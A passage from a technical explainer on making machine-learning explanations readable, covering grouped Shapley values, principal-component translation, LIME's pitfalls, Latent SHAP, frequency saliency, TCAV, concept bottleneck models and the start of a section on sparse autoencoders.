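| Adding up | How much credit do latitude and longitude get as separate pieces of information? | 8 | 4 |
| One player | How much does it matter to know where the block is? | 6 | 6 |
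| Union Shapley value | How much would be lost if the feature or group were missing? | 4 | 4 |

An estate agent never learns a latitude without a longitude, so the value that treats them as one player fits the agent's question best. If a developer also wants a separate value for each coordinate, the *Owen value* provides both the combined and the separate values. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group are adjacent, which here gives latitude 3, longitude 3 and income 6.

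Kępczyński and Skibski proposed the union Shapley value in the table because the other two methods can miss how much damage a group's absence would do. In their example, A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Adding up and the one-player method both give the pair A and B the same value as the pair A and C, even though removing A and C stops all production and removing A and B stops only half. The union value reflects this difference, but in the location example the values add up to 8 instead of 12, so they don't suit a chart whose bars should account for the whole prediction.

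Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that adding up the contributions of a group's features gives the same result as treating each group as a single player if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent. For marginal Shapley values, the first condition is enough. The child welfare model met that condition because it was a linear regression, so adding the contributions of the age bands gave the correct marginal value for age.

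Jullum and colleagues also ran simulations with ten features in three or five groups. In a linear regression, adding products of features from different groups made no noticeable difference. This follows from the formula above, since each product involved only one feature from any group. Correlation between groups did widen the gap, even with no products in the model, because they used conditional values. With these, knowing one feature changes the expected values of others, which creates interactions that aren't in the model.

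One of their results doesn't fit the formula. For a curved model whose interactions again joined one feature from each of two groups, they found a large gap even when all the features were independent, although the formula gives no gap in that case. Sampling error is the most likely explanation, because they estimated expected outputs from 1,000 random samples and the model's cubic terms make such estimates noisy.

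Computing values for groups directly also takes less computation. The number of terms in an exact calculation doubles with each additional feature or group, so going from 50 features to five groups cuts it by a factor of more than 10 trillion. Jullum and colleagues applied this to car insurance data, sorting 23 features into personal information, track record and details of the car. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record raised the predicted chance of a claim the most.

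### Undoing principal components

A principal component mixes many features, so relabelling it cannot make its contribution readable. But if the model is linear, a developer can calculate exactly what each original feature contributed.

Let $z_i$ be the standardised value of feature *i*, and let $a_{ij}$ be its weight in component *j*. The component's score is $c_j = \sum_i a_{ij} z_i$. A linear model with a constant *b* and a weight $w_j$ on each component predicts

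$$f = b + \sum_j w_j c_j = b + \sum_i \Bigl( \sum_j w_j a_{ij} \Bigr) z_i$$

The right-hand side is the same model written in terms of the original features. Filom and colleagues give the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model as its weight times its distance from its mean. Standardised features have a mean of zero, so

$$\phi_i = z_i \sum_j w_j a_{ij}$$

The earlier example of a simple but unreadable model predicted a price as 2.1 + 0.8 × (first component) − 0.3 × (second component). Suppose the components come from two features, bedrooms and population. The first is their standardised sum divided by √2, and the second is bedrooms minus population, also divided by √2. For a block with standardised values of 1.0 and 0.6, the contributions, rounded to two decimals, are:

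| Feature | Through the first component | Through the second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 0.57 | −0.21 | 0.35 |
| Population | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.82 |

The bottom row explains the prediction by component, and the last column explains it by feature. Both add up to 0.82. The reader can now see that more bedrooms raise the predicted price if population stays the same, because the combined weight on bedrooms is (0.8 − 0.3)/√2, or about 0.35 per standard deviation.

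The formula stays exact when the developer keeps only a few components, because it describes what the model does with the components it receives. If there are hundreds of original features, the developer can add up their contributions under broader headings. These sums are correct because a linear model has no interactions under the marginal definition.

None of this works for a nonlinear model. Suppose a model adds 10 to the price when the first component is above 1. The block's first component is 1.13, so the component contributes 10. If we treat an unknown feature as average, with a standardised value of 0, the component is 0.71 when only bedrooms are known and 0.42 when only population is known. Both features are needed to pass the threshold, so each gets 5.

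If the threshold is 0.5 instead, the component still contributes 10, but now only bedrooms can pass the threshold alone, so bedrooms get 10 and population gets 0. Since the same component contribution can go with a 5–5 split or a 10–0 split, no formula can recover the split from the component's contribution and the features' weights in it. The developer has to run the explanation algorithm again, treating the component calculation and the model as one function of the original features.

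Sometimes it makes sense to do the reverse and explain a model through components it never used. Brenning (2023), in *Interpreting Machine-Learning Models in Transformed Feature Space*, does this for a model that classifies land cover from 46 satellite measurements. Many of these are so closely correlated that their separate contributions are not very informative. The method also works with combinations that an expert defines, which are more likely to have a name that other experts recognise. Brenning recommends it where features are linearly dependent and their components summarise them meaningfully.

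### Running time and available software

Zytek and colleagues timed Pyreal on three datasets, each in versions of 10,000 and 20,000 rows, and averaged ten runs of every task. In the worst case, feature contributions on the 79-feature Ames Housing dataset, a readable explanation took 86.86 per cent longer than one in the model's format. The percentage is high largely because the explanation algorithm, a version of SHAP for linear models, is very fast. Translation added almost nothing to the running time of permutation importance, because that algorithm is slow and produces only one set of scores to translate.

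Pyreal took between 7.74 per cent less time and 8.64 per cent more time than hand-written code that produced the same readable explanations. Converting the results into a more convenient data structure could increase the running time by a much larger percentage, but it added at most about 0.4 seconds per 1,000 rows on a desktop processor.

The larger saving is in the developer's time. Without Pyreal, a developer would need about 50 lines of code to do what a short Pyreal program does, and would have to rewrite over a third of them for another type of explanation. That code is also easy to get wrong. The version printed in the paper deletes the one-hot columns just before it tries to add up their contributions, so it would stop with an error. In a very small test, seven people with at least some machine-learning experience gave Pyreal a lukewarm average of 3.42 out of 5 for how easy it was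 to learn.

In December 2023, Zytek and colleagues compared Pyreal with 12 other explanation tools, including SHAP, LIME and scikit-learn, and found explanation transforms in none of them. Other software takes the alternative route of calculating contributions for the right features in the first place:

- TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, originally left developers no option but to add up one-hot columns. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) extends it to groups of features that act as single players.
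- Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, estimate conditional values with decision trees that accept categories directly. In their simulations, even the fastest method that required one-hot encoding took two to five times as long.
- The package *shapr* (2025), for the languages R and Python, can estimate conditional values for purely categorical data by counting how often each combination occurs. This suits categories with few possible values. Jullum and colleagues added their method for groups to the R version in 2021.

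*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (January 2026) combines a scikit-learn pipeline with general-purpose versions of SHAP. These versions can be slower than those written for one type of model, but they work the same way for decision trees and neural networks.

These tools produce contributions for original features or groups of them, but they don't convert a pair of coordinates into a place name such as San Bruno. A developer who wants a bar for the neighbourhood can group latitude and longitude, calculate one contribution for the group, and look up the neighbourhood's name for the label.

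## Explaining when the translation cannot be reversed

The rules for tables work because every contribution already belongs to a feature, or a small group of features, that someone can name. Pixels can't be named this way because a smile, for example, isn't a fixed set of pixels that a developer could group and label. The numbers in a word embedding have no names either.

To explain a prediction about a face in readable terms, a program has to change the description, for instance by removing the smile, and determine what the model would then predict. But the model accepts only pixels, and many pictures fit the description "the same face, not smiling". The program must either choose one of them or estimate the prediction without a picture.

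### How LIME works

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, creates variants of the case by deleting or covering random parts, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. Variants closer to the original count for more in the fitting. The surrogate is linear and predicts the outputs from a list that marks each part as 1 for present or 0 for absent, though it uses only a few of the parts. LIME presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

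Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *f* is the complex model and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of simple models. Each variant is represented both in full, as *z*, and as a list of 1s and 0s, *z*′. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, and the second, Ω, penalises complexity. For text, Ω is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* words and zero otherwise, so the developer limits the length of the explanation by choosing *K*. The weight of a variant is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows.

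Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review is "This film was not bad". Each of its five words can be kept or deleted, which gives 2⁵ = 32 variants. Suppose also that only "not" and "bad" affect the model, and that σ is set so that each deleted word halves a variant's weight. A linear model fitted to all 32 variants then has a coefficient of 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0 for the other words, with a constant of about 0.23.

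| Words kept | Model's probability | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| "not" only | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| "bad" only | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The weight for "bad" averages two opposite effects. Adding "bad" raises the probability by 0.3 if "not" is present and lowers it by 0.3 otherwise. Variants that contain "not" count twice as much, so the average is (2 × 0.3 − 0.3)/3 = 0.1. If all variants counted equally, "bad" would get 0 and "not" would get 0.3, and a reader might conclude that the model does not use "bad". The explanation therefore depends on σ, a setting that readers rarely see.

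A linear surrogate can't represent a word whose effect reverses when another word is present. If the developer treats "not bad" as a single part, the phrase gets a weight of 0.3 and the surrogate matches the model exactly for every remaining variant.

A 20-word sentence has over a million variants, so LIME normally uses a random sample. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Inception, an image classifier, took about ten minutes. Random sampling also means that two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to improve LIME, lists this instability as one of five recurring problems. Drawing more samples reduces it but takes longer.

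Even an imperfect surrogate can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that was 94 per cent accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Anyone who could read the list could see that the classifier had learned a pattern in this collection that would not hold elsewhere.

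### Removing part of a picture

Deleting part of a text is easy, because most text models accept a sentence with words missing. An image classifier can't accept a picture with a hole in it, so LIME covers the "absent" patches with a colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that choices like this determine what an explanation means. The weight on a patch of sky measures how the prediction changes when a particular colour replaces that patch, which may differ from how it would change if the sky were absent.

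By default, LIME fills each patch with its own average colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph of an Eskimo dog by covering every patch except one. They repeated the test in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (2024), an extended version of the paper, and got slightly different results.

| Covering on all patches but one | Probability of "Eskimo dog", 2020 (%) | Probability of "Eskimo dog", 2024 (%) |
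|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 84 |
| Each patch's average colour | 77 | 78 |
| A different random colour for each patch | Not reported | 56 |
| Black | 9 | 15 |

Filling patches with their average colour barely affected the prediction because it only blurred the picture. A patch of snow became an off-white patch, and the edges between patches still traced the outline of the dog. LIME would assign little importance to the covered patches based on such variants.

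One photograph may not be representative, so Sokol and Flach also ran a larger experiment in 2024. They divided images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into between 5 and 40 patches and covered random selections of them in 11 different ways. Covering patches with their average colour hid less from the classifier than any of the other ten methods, and the gap widened as the patches became smaller and more uniform. The other ten methods performed about equally well.

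These results led Sokol and Flach to question a famous LIME example, in which a classifier appeared to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. If LIME replaced snow with something that looked like snow, its estimate of the snow's influence was unreliable. But this flaw would normally make snow look less important than it was, so it gives little reason to doubt that the classifier relied on snow.

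Black is not neutral either. The low figures for black may partly reflect the model's response to a mostly black picture, unlike anything in its training data. White would be a poor cover for a snowy scene, and a blue patch might look like sky or water. A developer could instead fill the gap with a plausible background, as photo editors do when they remove an object, but this is hard to automate unless each patch contains a complete object. An easier precaution is to repeat the explanation with several colours and distrust any patch whose weight changes a lot.

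### Bins that merge different cases

LIME loses information about numerical columns in two stages. It first sorts each column's values into bins, usually quartiles, which each hold a quarter of the training cases. It then records only whether a value falls in the same bin as the case it is explaining. Sokol and Flach give the example of a feature divided at 40 and 80 and a case with a value of 70.

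Suppose the feature is age and a model predicts a 70-year-old patient's chance of recovering from an illness:

| Age | Code when explaining the 70-year-old | Model's predicted chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 | 90% |
| 40 to 79 | 1 | 50% |
| 80 and over | 0 | 10% |

The code 0 covers both a 25-year-old and a 90-year-old. To run the model on a variant with this code, LIME has to pick one of the two outer bins at random and draw an age from it. If half of these variants are young and half are old, their average prediction is 50 per cent, the same as for the patient's own bin. Age then gets a weight of zero, even though the model depends on it heavily.

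If seven out of ten samples are young, the average is 66 per cent, and being aged 40 to 79 appears to lower the patient's chances by 16 percentage points. If seven out of ten are old, it appears to raise them by 16 points. Sokol and Flach show algebraically that the weights of a linear surrogate generally depend on how many samples fall in each region. Someone could therefore change an explanation by changing where the samples fall, without changing the model.

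Finer bins don't help much, because the second stage merges everything outside the patient's own bin. A developer can avoid the random reconstruction by sampling complete patient records in the original format and running the model on them before converting their ages to codes. However, the code 0 still combines young and old patients. The samples also no longer cluster around the patient automatically, so the developer has to decide which patients count as similar.

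Sokol and Flach's main remedy is to use a decision tree as the surrogate. Fitting the tree sets the boundaries where the model's predictions change, and the tree can keep the two outer groups apart. In the example, it would split patients at age 40 and then at age 80, giving three groups with predictions of 90, 50 and 10 per cent.

They compared trees with quartile bins on four datasets, measuring how mixed the outcomes were within each region. For categorical outcomes, they used *Gini impurity*, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the categories, where *p* is a category's share of the cases in the region. A region with eight cases of one category and two of another scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and a region with only one category scores 0. Trees reached a given level of uniformity with far fewer regions. On a dataset of Boston house prices, a tree covering all the data needed 80 regions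 to outperform quartile bins that used 441. On a diabetes dataset, it needed 224, compared with 428.

The comparison favours trees, because a tree's boundaries are fitted to reduce this kind of impurity, while quartiles don't depend on outcomes. Sokol and Flach also used the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, and they didn't test the trees on readers. A tree with 80 regions is too large for anyone to take in, although explaining one case takes only the path to its region. The boundaries may also be unfamiliar to the reader, so a developer may have to accept a slightly worse fit to get familiar ones.

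### Latent SHAP

A program can't cover or delete some readable features. No patch of a photograph contains "young", for example. One response is to train software that converts model inputs into readable features and back. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) calculates Shapley values for learned features that can be decoded back into model inputs. But a good decoder is hard to build, and many developers already have a one-way converter, such as a classifier that labels faces as smiling or wearing a hat.

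Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, designed a method that needs only the one-way conversion. To explain a model's score for a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Collect a background set of other photographs and convert each into readable attributes.
2. Write hypothetical descriptions that combine some of the person's attributes with other people's, such as this person's smile with someone else's hat. The model can't score these, because they have no pixels.
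3. Mix the pixels of the person's photograph with those of the background photographs, run the model on each mixture, and convert each mixture into attributes. This produces a list of descriptions with known scores.
4. Estimate the score of each hypothetical description from the known scores, giving more weight to similar descriptions.
5. Use the estimates to calculate a Shapley value for each attribute.

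The fourth step replaces the missing decoder. If *r* is a hypothetical description, $z_j$ is one of the mixtures and *h* is the one-way conversion, the estimated score is

$$\hat{y}(r) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\pi(r,\,h(z_j))}\, f(z_j)}{\sum_j e^{\pi(r,\,h(z_j))}}$$

where π is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very different description. With this formula, a perfect match counts only about 2.7 times as much as a description with nothing in common. Suppose one mixture matches perfectly and scores 0.9, and another is completely different and scores 0.1. The estimate is about 0.68. Such estimates are pulled towards the overall average, which would tend to make the attributes' contributions too small.

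Bitton and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known right answer. They trained a classifier on eight artificial features to detect whether the first four added up to more than the last four, and used principal components as the "readable" features. Because components can be converted back to the original features exactly, they could calculate the correct values with ordinary SHAP. They compared these with the method's values by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

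With 200 background examples, the average similarity over 500 test cases was 0.93. When the researchers added random errors of up to about 15 per cent of each feature's standard deviation to the conversion, the average fell to between 0.78 and 0.9. Calculating SHAP values for the original features and then applying the component formula to them gave very poor results, because the formula converts data and contributions don't follow the same rule.

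Cosine similarity ignores size, however. If the correct contributions are 4 and −2 and the method returns 2 and −1, the similarity is still 1. The test therefore supports the method's account of which features matter most and in which direction, but not the absolute sizes of their contributions. The test problem was also very simple, with eight features and a nearly linear classifier.

Bitton and colleagues then explained a model that classified celebrities' faces as attractive or not. A second network supplied 39 attributes, such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". Its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, was 82.7 per cent, so it made a fair number of mistakes. In one explanation, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh with 50 background photographs but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

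Bitton and colleagues had no correct answer to compare these explanations with, so they instead pointed out that the contributions agreed with correlations in the data, where faces labelled as wearing heavy makeup were more often labelled attractive. This agreement is weak evidence about the model, because the method would probably produce it even if the model responded to something else.

The method assumes a statistical relationship between the readable features and the model's inputs, and it can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. If smiling people tend to appear in brighter photographs and the model responds to brightness, the explanation may attribute the model's output to "smiling". Adding "brightness" to the attributes would help, but only a developer who already suspected that brightness mattered would think to add it.

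*Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, adds a second controlled test, using dSprites, a dataset of simple computer-generated shapes. It also applies the method to language models and to cybersecurity, where analysts, like those who wanted raw logs, may need explanations in terms the model never received.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) takes a more demanding approach to the problem of accompanying features, requiring an invertible mapping from concepts to model inputs and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. A developer who has both can ask what the model would predict if one concept changed and the others changed in response. The framework still assumes that the chosen concepts cover enough of what the model relies on, and few applications have a trustworthy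 causal model.

### Time series and frequencies

A heart monitor recording is as hard to explain as a photograph, because a single reading means little by itself. *FreqLens* (2026), a paper on forecasting, notes that methods that assign credit to individual moments can't directly identify a repeating pattern. But engineers have long described signals by their *frequencies*, the rates at which patterns repeat. The standard conversion to frequencies, the Fourier transform, can be reversed exactly.

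Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, use this to explain models that receive ordinary readings. They adapt *integrated gradients*, a method that moves gradually from a neutral baseline to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. If *T* converts readings *x* into readable components *z*, and *ẑ* is the baseline, the contribution of component *i* is

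$$(z_i - \hat{z}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\, dt$$

where *t* runs from the baseline to the input. The inverse $T^{-1}$ turns each intermediate set of components back into readings, so the model always gets an input it can use. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Frequencies involve complex numbers, for which Kechris and colleagues derive a more general formula.

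They applied it to a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. A clean pulse signal has one component at the heart's frequency and a weaker one at twice that frequency. Arm movements add other components. In one recording, the model was off by less than one beat per minute, and the explanation highlighted the two heart frequencies. In another, the model was off by about 27 beats per minute, and the explanation highlighted interference. Someone who knows how a pulse signal should look can use these explanations to decide which estimates to trust.

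Deleting the 3 per cent of frequencies with the highest contributions changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3 per cent of individual moments. Part of the gap probably arises because a regular pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread across every moment, rather than from the quality of the explanations. Still, that concentration makes frequencies better terms for an explanation here.

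Other signals need other components. To explain a seizure detector, Kechris and colleagues separated brain recordings into independent sources, such as epileptic activity and muscle movement. For a forecasting model, they separated the long-term trend from the seasonal pattern and found that the model's long-range errors came mostly from underestimating the trend. They warn that badly chosen components will still produce a clean-looking chart.

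Other researchers have given up exact reversal for more convenient components. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) splits a signal into bands of neighbouring frequencies, since natural signals rarely sit at a single frequency. The bands needn't add up exactly to the original signal. The method then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band to find a small set that preserves the model's prediction. This requires access to the model's gradients, its internal rates of change. An earlier method from the same group, *FreqRISE* (2024), masks random frequencies and measures the effect on the prediction. It works with any model but requires many more predictions.

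### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how a developer can get from a changed readable description back to the model:

| What the developer can do | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the exact input, or calculate contributions first and attach names afterwards | Exact translation | Whether the components or groups suit the reader's question |
| Build a plausible input, for instance by deleting a word or covering a patch | A surrogate such as LIME | Whether the explanation survives new random samples, other stand-ins and other values of σ, and how closely the surrogate fits the model |
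| Only convert inputs into readable terms | A learned mapping such as Latent SHAP | How often the mapping mislabels cases like the reader's, and whether a larger background set changes the ranking |

Exact translation is preferable where possible, because it adds no approximation beyond that of the explanation algorithm, and it is possible more often than it may seem. For example, if a table's columns already mean something to the reader, a developer doesn't need LIME's bins. The developer can calculate contributions for the columns directly and add a label such as "aged 40 to 79" to the chart.

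Of the other two, a surrogate is usually safer when the readable terms correspond to parts of the input, because the model scores every variant, so no prediction has to be estimated. A learned mapping is worth its extra assumptions when the reader's terms describe the whole input, as "young" does for a face. Before relying on one, the developer can train a simple model to predict the complex model's output from the readable terms alone. If it predicts poorly, the terms probably miss something important, and the developer should add more or look for concepts in the network's internal activations. If it predicts well, the terms could still merely correlate with what the model uses, so the developer should also change one of them in a few real inputs, for example by retouching a smile, and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

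## Finding human concepts inside neural networks

A program can describe a photograph as "smiling, wearing a hat" even when no one knows whether the model represents a smile internally. A deep neural network learns its own features, which developers neither choose nor name. It processes an input in layers, each combining the previous layer's numbers into new ones. In an image classifier, some numbers in the early layers respond to edges, and some in later layers may respond to stripes or wheels.

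Somebody knows what each column in a table means, so the difficulty is keeping track of that meaning as the data changes form. With a neural network, developers first have to connect the features to words. They can search a trained network for a concept the reader already has, train a new network that has to use named concepts, or let a network learn freely and label its features afterwards.

### Searching for a concept with TCAV

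The best-known search method is *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues built on their idea of defining a concept by example. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a user does the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept, found with a search engine.
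2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".
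5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for photograph *x*, *h* is the rest of the network up to its zebra score, and *v* is the concept vector. The gradient ∇*h* records how quickly the score rises as each activation increases. Suppose a layer has only two activations and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for photograph A is (2, −0.5), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a step towards "striped" raises the score. If the gradient for photograph B is (−1, 0.5), the sensitivity is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and the same step lowers it. The TCAV score for these two photographs is 0.5.

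The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes comparing the concept's score with the scores of "concepts" made of randomly chosen pictures. A real concept's score should be significantly different.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers and confirmed some expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras. They also used the vectors to find associations in the examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

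TCAV's main attraction here is that it starts from the reader's vocabulary. A doctor can ask about any visible sign they can illustrate, even one the developers didn't think of, without retraining the network. Yeh and colleagues report an experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested whether people understand the answers. The researchers trained networks on pictures with a caption at the bottom, such as a cab labelled "cab", so that one network relied on the caption and another on the object. They then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which was which. People almost always answered correctly with TCAV scores, but with heatmaps showing the important pixels, only 52 per cent did, about what guessing would achieve.

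That tests understanding rather than preference, which few of the user studies did. It was also an easy test for TCAV, because the researchers already knew the two candidate answers and could score each one separately. A user who doesn't suspect that the model uses the caption has no reason to test for it.

A TCAV score describes a whole class, so it can't explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label. Other researchers have adapted the method to explain individual predictions, and one version combines it with LIME.

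### Why the scores change between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that someone could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same network and concept, only because the program drew different random pictures. The first score suggests that the concept favours the class, and the second suggests no consistent effect.

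They prove that the concept vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, so doubling *N* roughly halves the variance. Experiments on images, tables, text and mixed data showed the same pattern. But the TCAV score may stay unstable however many examples the user adds, because it counts only whether each sensitivity is above zero. If a photograph's sensitivity is very close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can move it from positive to negative or back.

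Kim and colleagues addressed this by averaging the scores from many runs, and Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. But with a fixed supply of random pictures, more runs mean fewer pictures for each vector. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose using all the pictures for a single vector and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. Each photograph contributes Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets how steeply it rises. The curve rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero.

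The two photographs from the earlier example show the effect. Suppose a new random sample moves the concept vector from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.4, 0.92), and α is 2:

| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of photograph A | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity of photograph B | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary TCAV score | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Smooth score | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The small change in photograph B doubles the ordinary score but barely changes the smooth one. The two smooth scores are unusually close in this example, but a gradual count always limits the error that values near zero can cause. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for α. One gives the same average as the many-run method with no more variance, and the other turns each photograph's contribution into a calibrated probability that the concept favours the class.

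A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The user labels a vector "striped" because of the pictures used to create it, but it may represent more than stripes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* that a vector can be *entangled* with a related concept, so that a score for "striped" also includes some of the network's response to, say, red. The vector can also depend on position, representing "stripes on the right of the picture". Vectors for the same concept in two layers may not have the same effect on the output, so a result for one layer may not hold for the whole network.

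Nicolson and colleagues tested these problems on generated pictures in which they controlled every shape, colour and texture, and on a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. For melanoma, entanglement made some explanations impossible to interpret, and the choice of pictures without the concept substantially changed what the vector meant. They recommend computing vectors in several layers, checking whether related concepts overlap as expected, and mapping where in the picture a vector responds. A doctor could help with the second check, since knowing which signs should occur together takes medical knowledge.

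### Concept bottleneck models

A developer who can train a new network can build human concepts into it instead of searching for them afterwards. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts and then use only those to predict the answer. To identify a bird, the network might estimate its wing colour and beak shape, and a second stage would combine these into a score for each species. Training penalises both wrong concepts and wrong answers. If the second stage is linear, each concept's contribution to a score is its weight times its value. A bird-watcher who sees that the network has misjudged the wing colour can correct that value and rerun the second stage.

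Somebody has to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive. The concept values can also carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called *leakage*. For example, crows and ravens both have black wings, but a network that outputs "black wings" as a probability could learn to give crows 0.95 and ravens 0.99, because the gap helps the second stage separate the species. A reader would see "black wings: yes" for both birds and conclude that the wings had determined the classification, when the gap may reflect the beak.

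Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 closes this channel, but accuracy may fall if the network relied on it. If the two stages are trained separately, training no longer pushes the network to encode the species in the concept values, though the values may still correlate with the species. Even an accurate concept value can be based on the wrong evidence. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Raman and colleagues in which some bottleneck models predicted a concept from parts of the picture far from the object.

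When the list of named concepts is too short to contain what the task requires, the network either loses accuracy or leaks the missing information through in some other form. *Concept bottleneck generative models*, which Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2024, add a separate set of unnamed features for that information, with a penalty that discourages overlap with the named concepts. An explanation can then at least show how much of an output the named concepts don't cover.

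### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply this design to Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model built by the company Guide Labs. No existing list of concepts was long enough, so they made one by extracting hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merging them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to mark which concepts appear in each passage, and used it on more than a trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process.

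Before a language model produces a token, it condenses the context into a list of numbers *h*. Its score for a candidate token *y* is $h \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is that token's list of weights. Steerling-8B has an extra module that makes *h* a sum of separate parts, so the score is a sum too:

$$h \cdot W_y = h_{\text{named}} \cdot W_y + h_{\text{unnamed}} \cdot W_y + h_{\text{rest}} \cdot W_y$$

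The named part divides further into one term per concept. As in a linear regression, these contributions are exact and require no surrogate or sampling. However, they explain only the last step, and how the network determines whether a concept is present is as hard to follow as in any other model.

Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is running, and trace an output to input tokens or training data. Tracing to input tokens benefits from the model's training, in which it learns to fill in masked tokens. Because masked positions are common in training, masking a word doesn't create an unfamiliar input the way blacking out a patch does for an image classifier.

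Madsen and colleagues report the price in several ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average benchmark performance | Within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size |
| Computing power used to train those models | Roughly 2 to 16 times as much |
| Training data for Steerling-8B | 1.2 trillion tokens, then 150 billion more with added code and mathematics |
| Share of parameters in the concept module | 4 per cent |

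The 10 per cent gap combines the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training, so it doesn't show how much is due to interpretability alone. A better guide is a series of smaller models trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly less efficient, and this loss did not grow with scale. This is evidence against the common assumption that readable structure reduces efficiency more as models improve, although the largest commercial models are far beyond the range tested.

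Their four measures of interpretability also improved with scale. For example, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each output through them. These measures describe the model, not how well a reader understands it. A list of 33,000 concepts drawn from web pages, code and academic writing will include many that a loan officer knows, but it may lack distinctions that one lender's staff use every day.

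### Labelling features after training

Most networks in use have no such module, and their developers won't retrain them to add one, so the remaining option is to label the features they already have. The obvious candidates are *neurons*, the individual units that produce activations, but early researchers found some that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

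Researchers responded by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the activations. It converts a layer's activations *a* into a much longer list *z*, and then tries to rebuild *a* from it:

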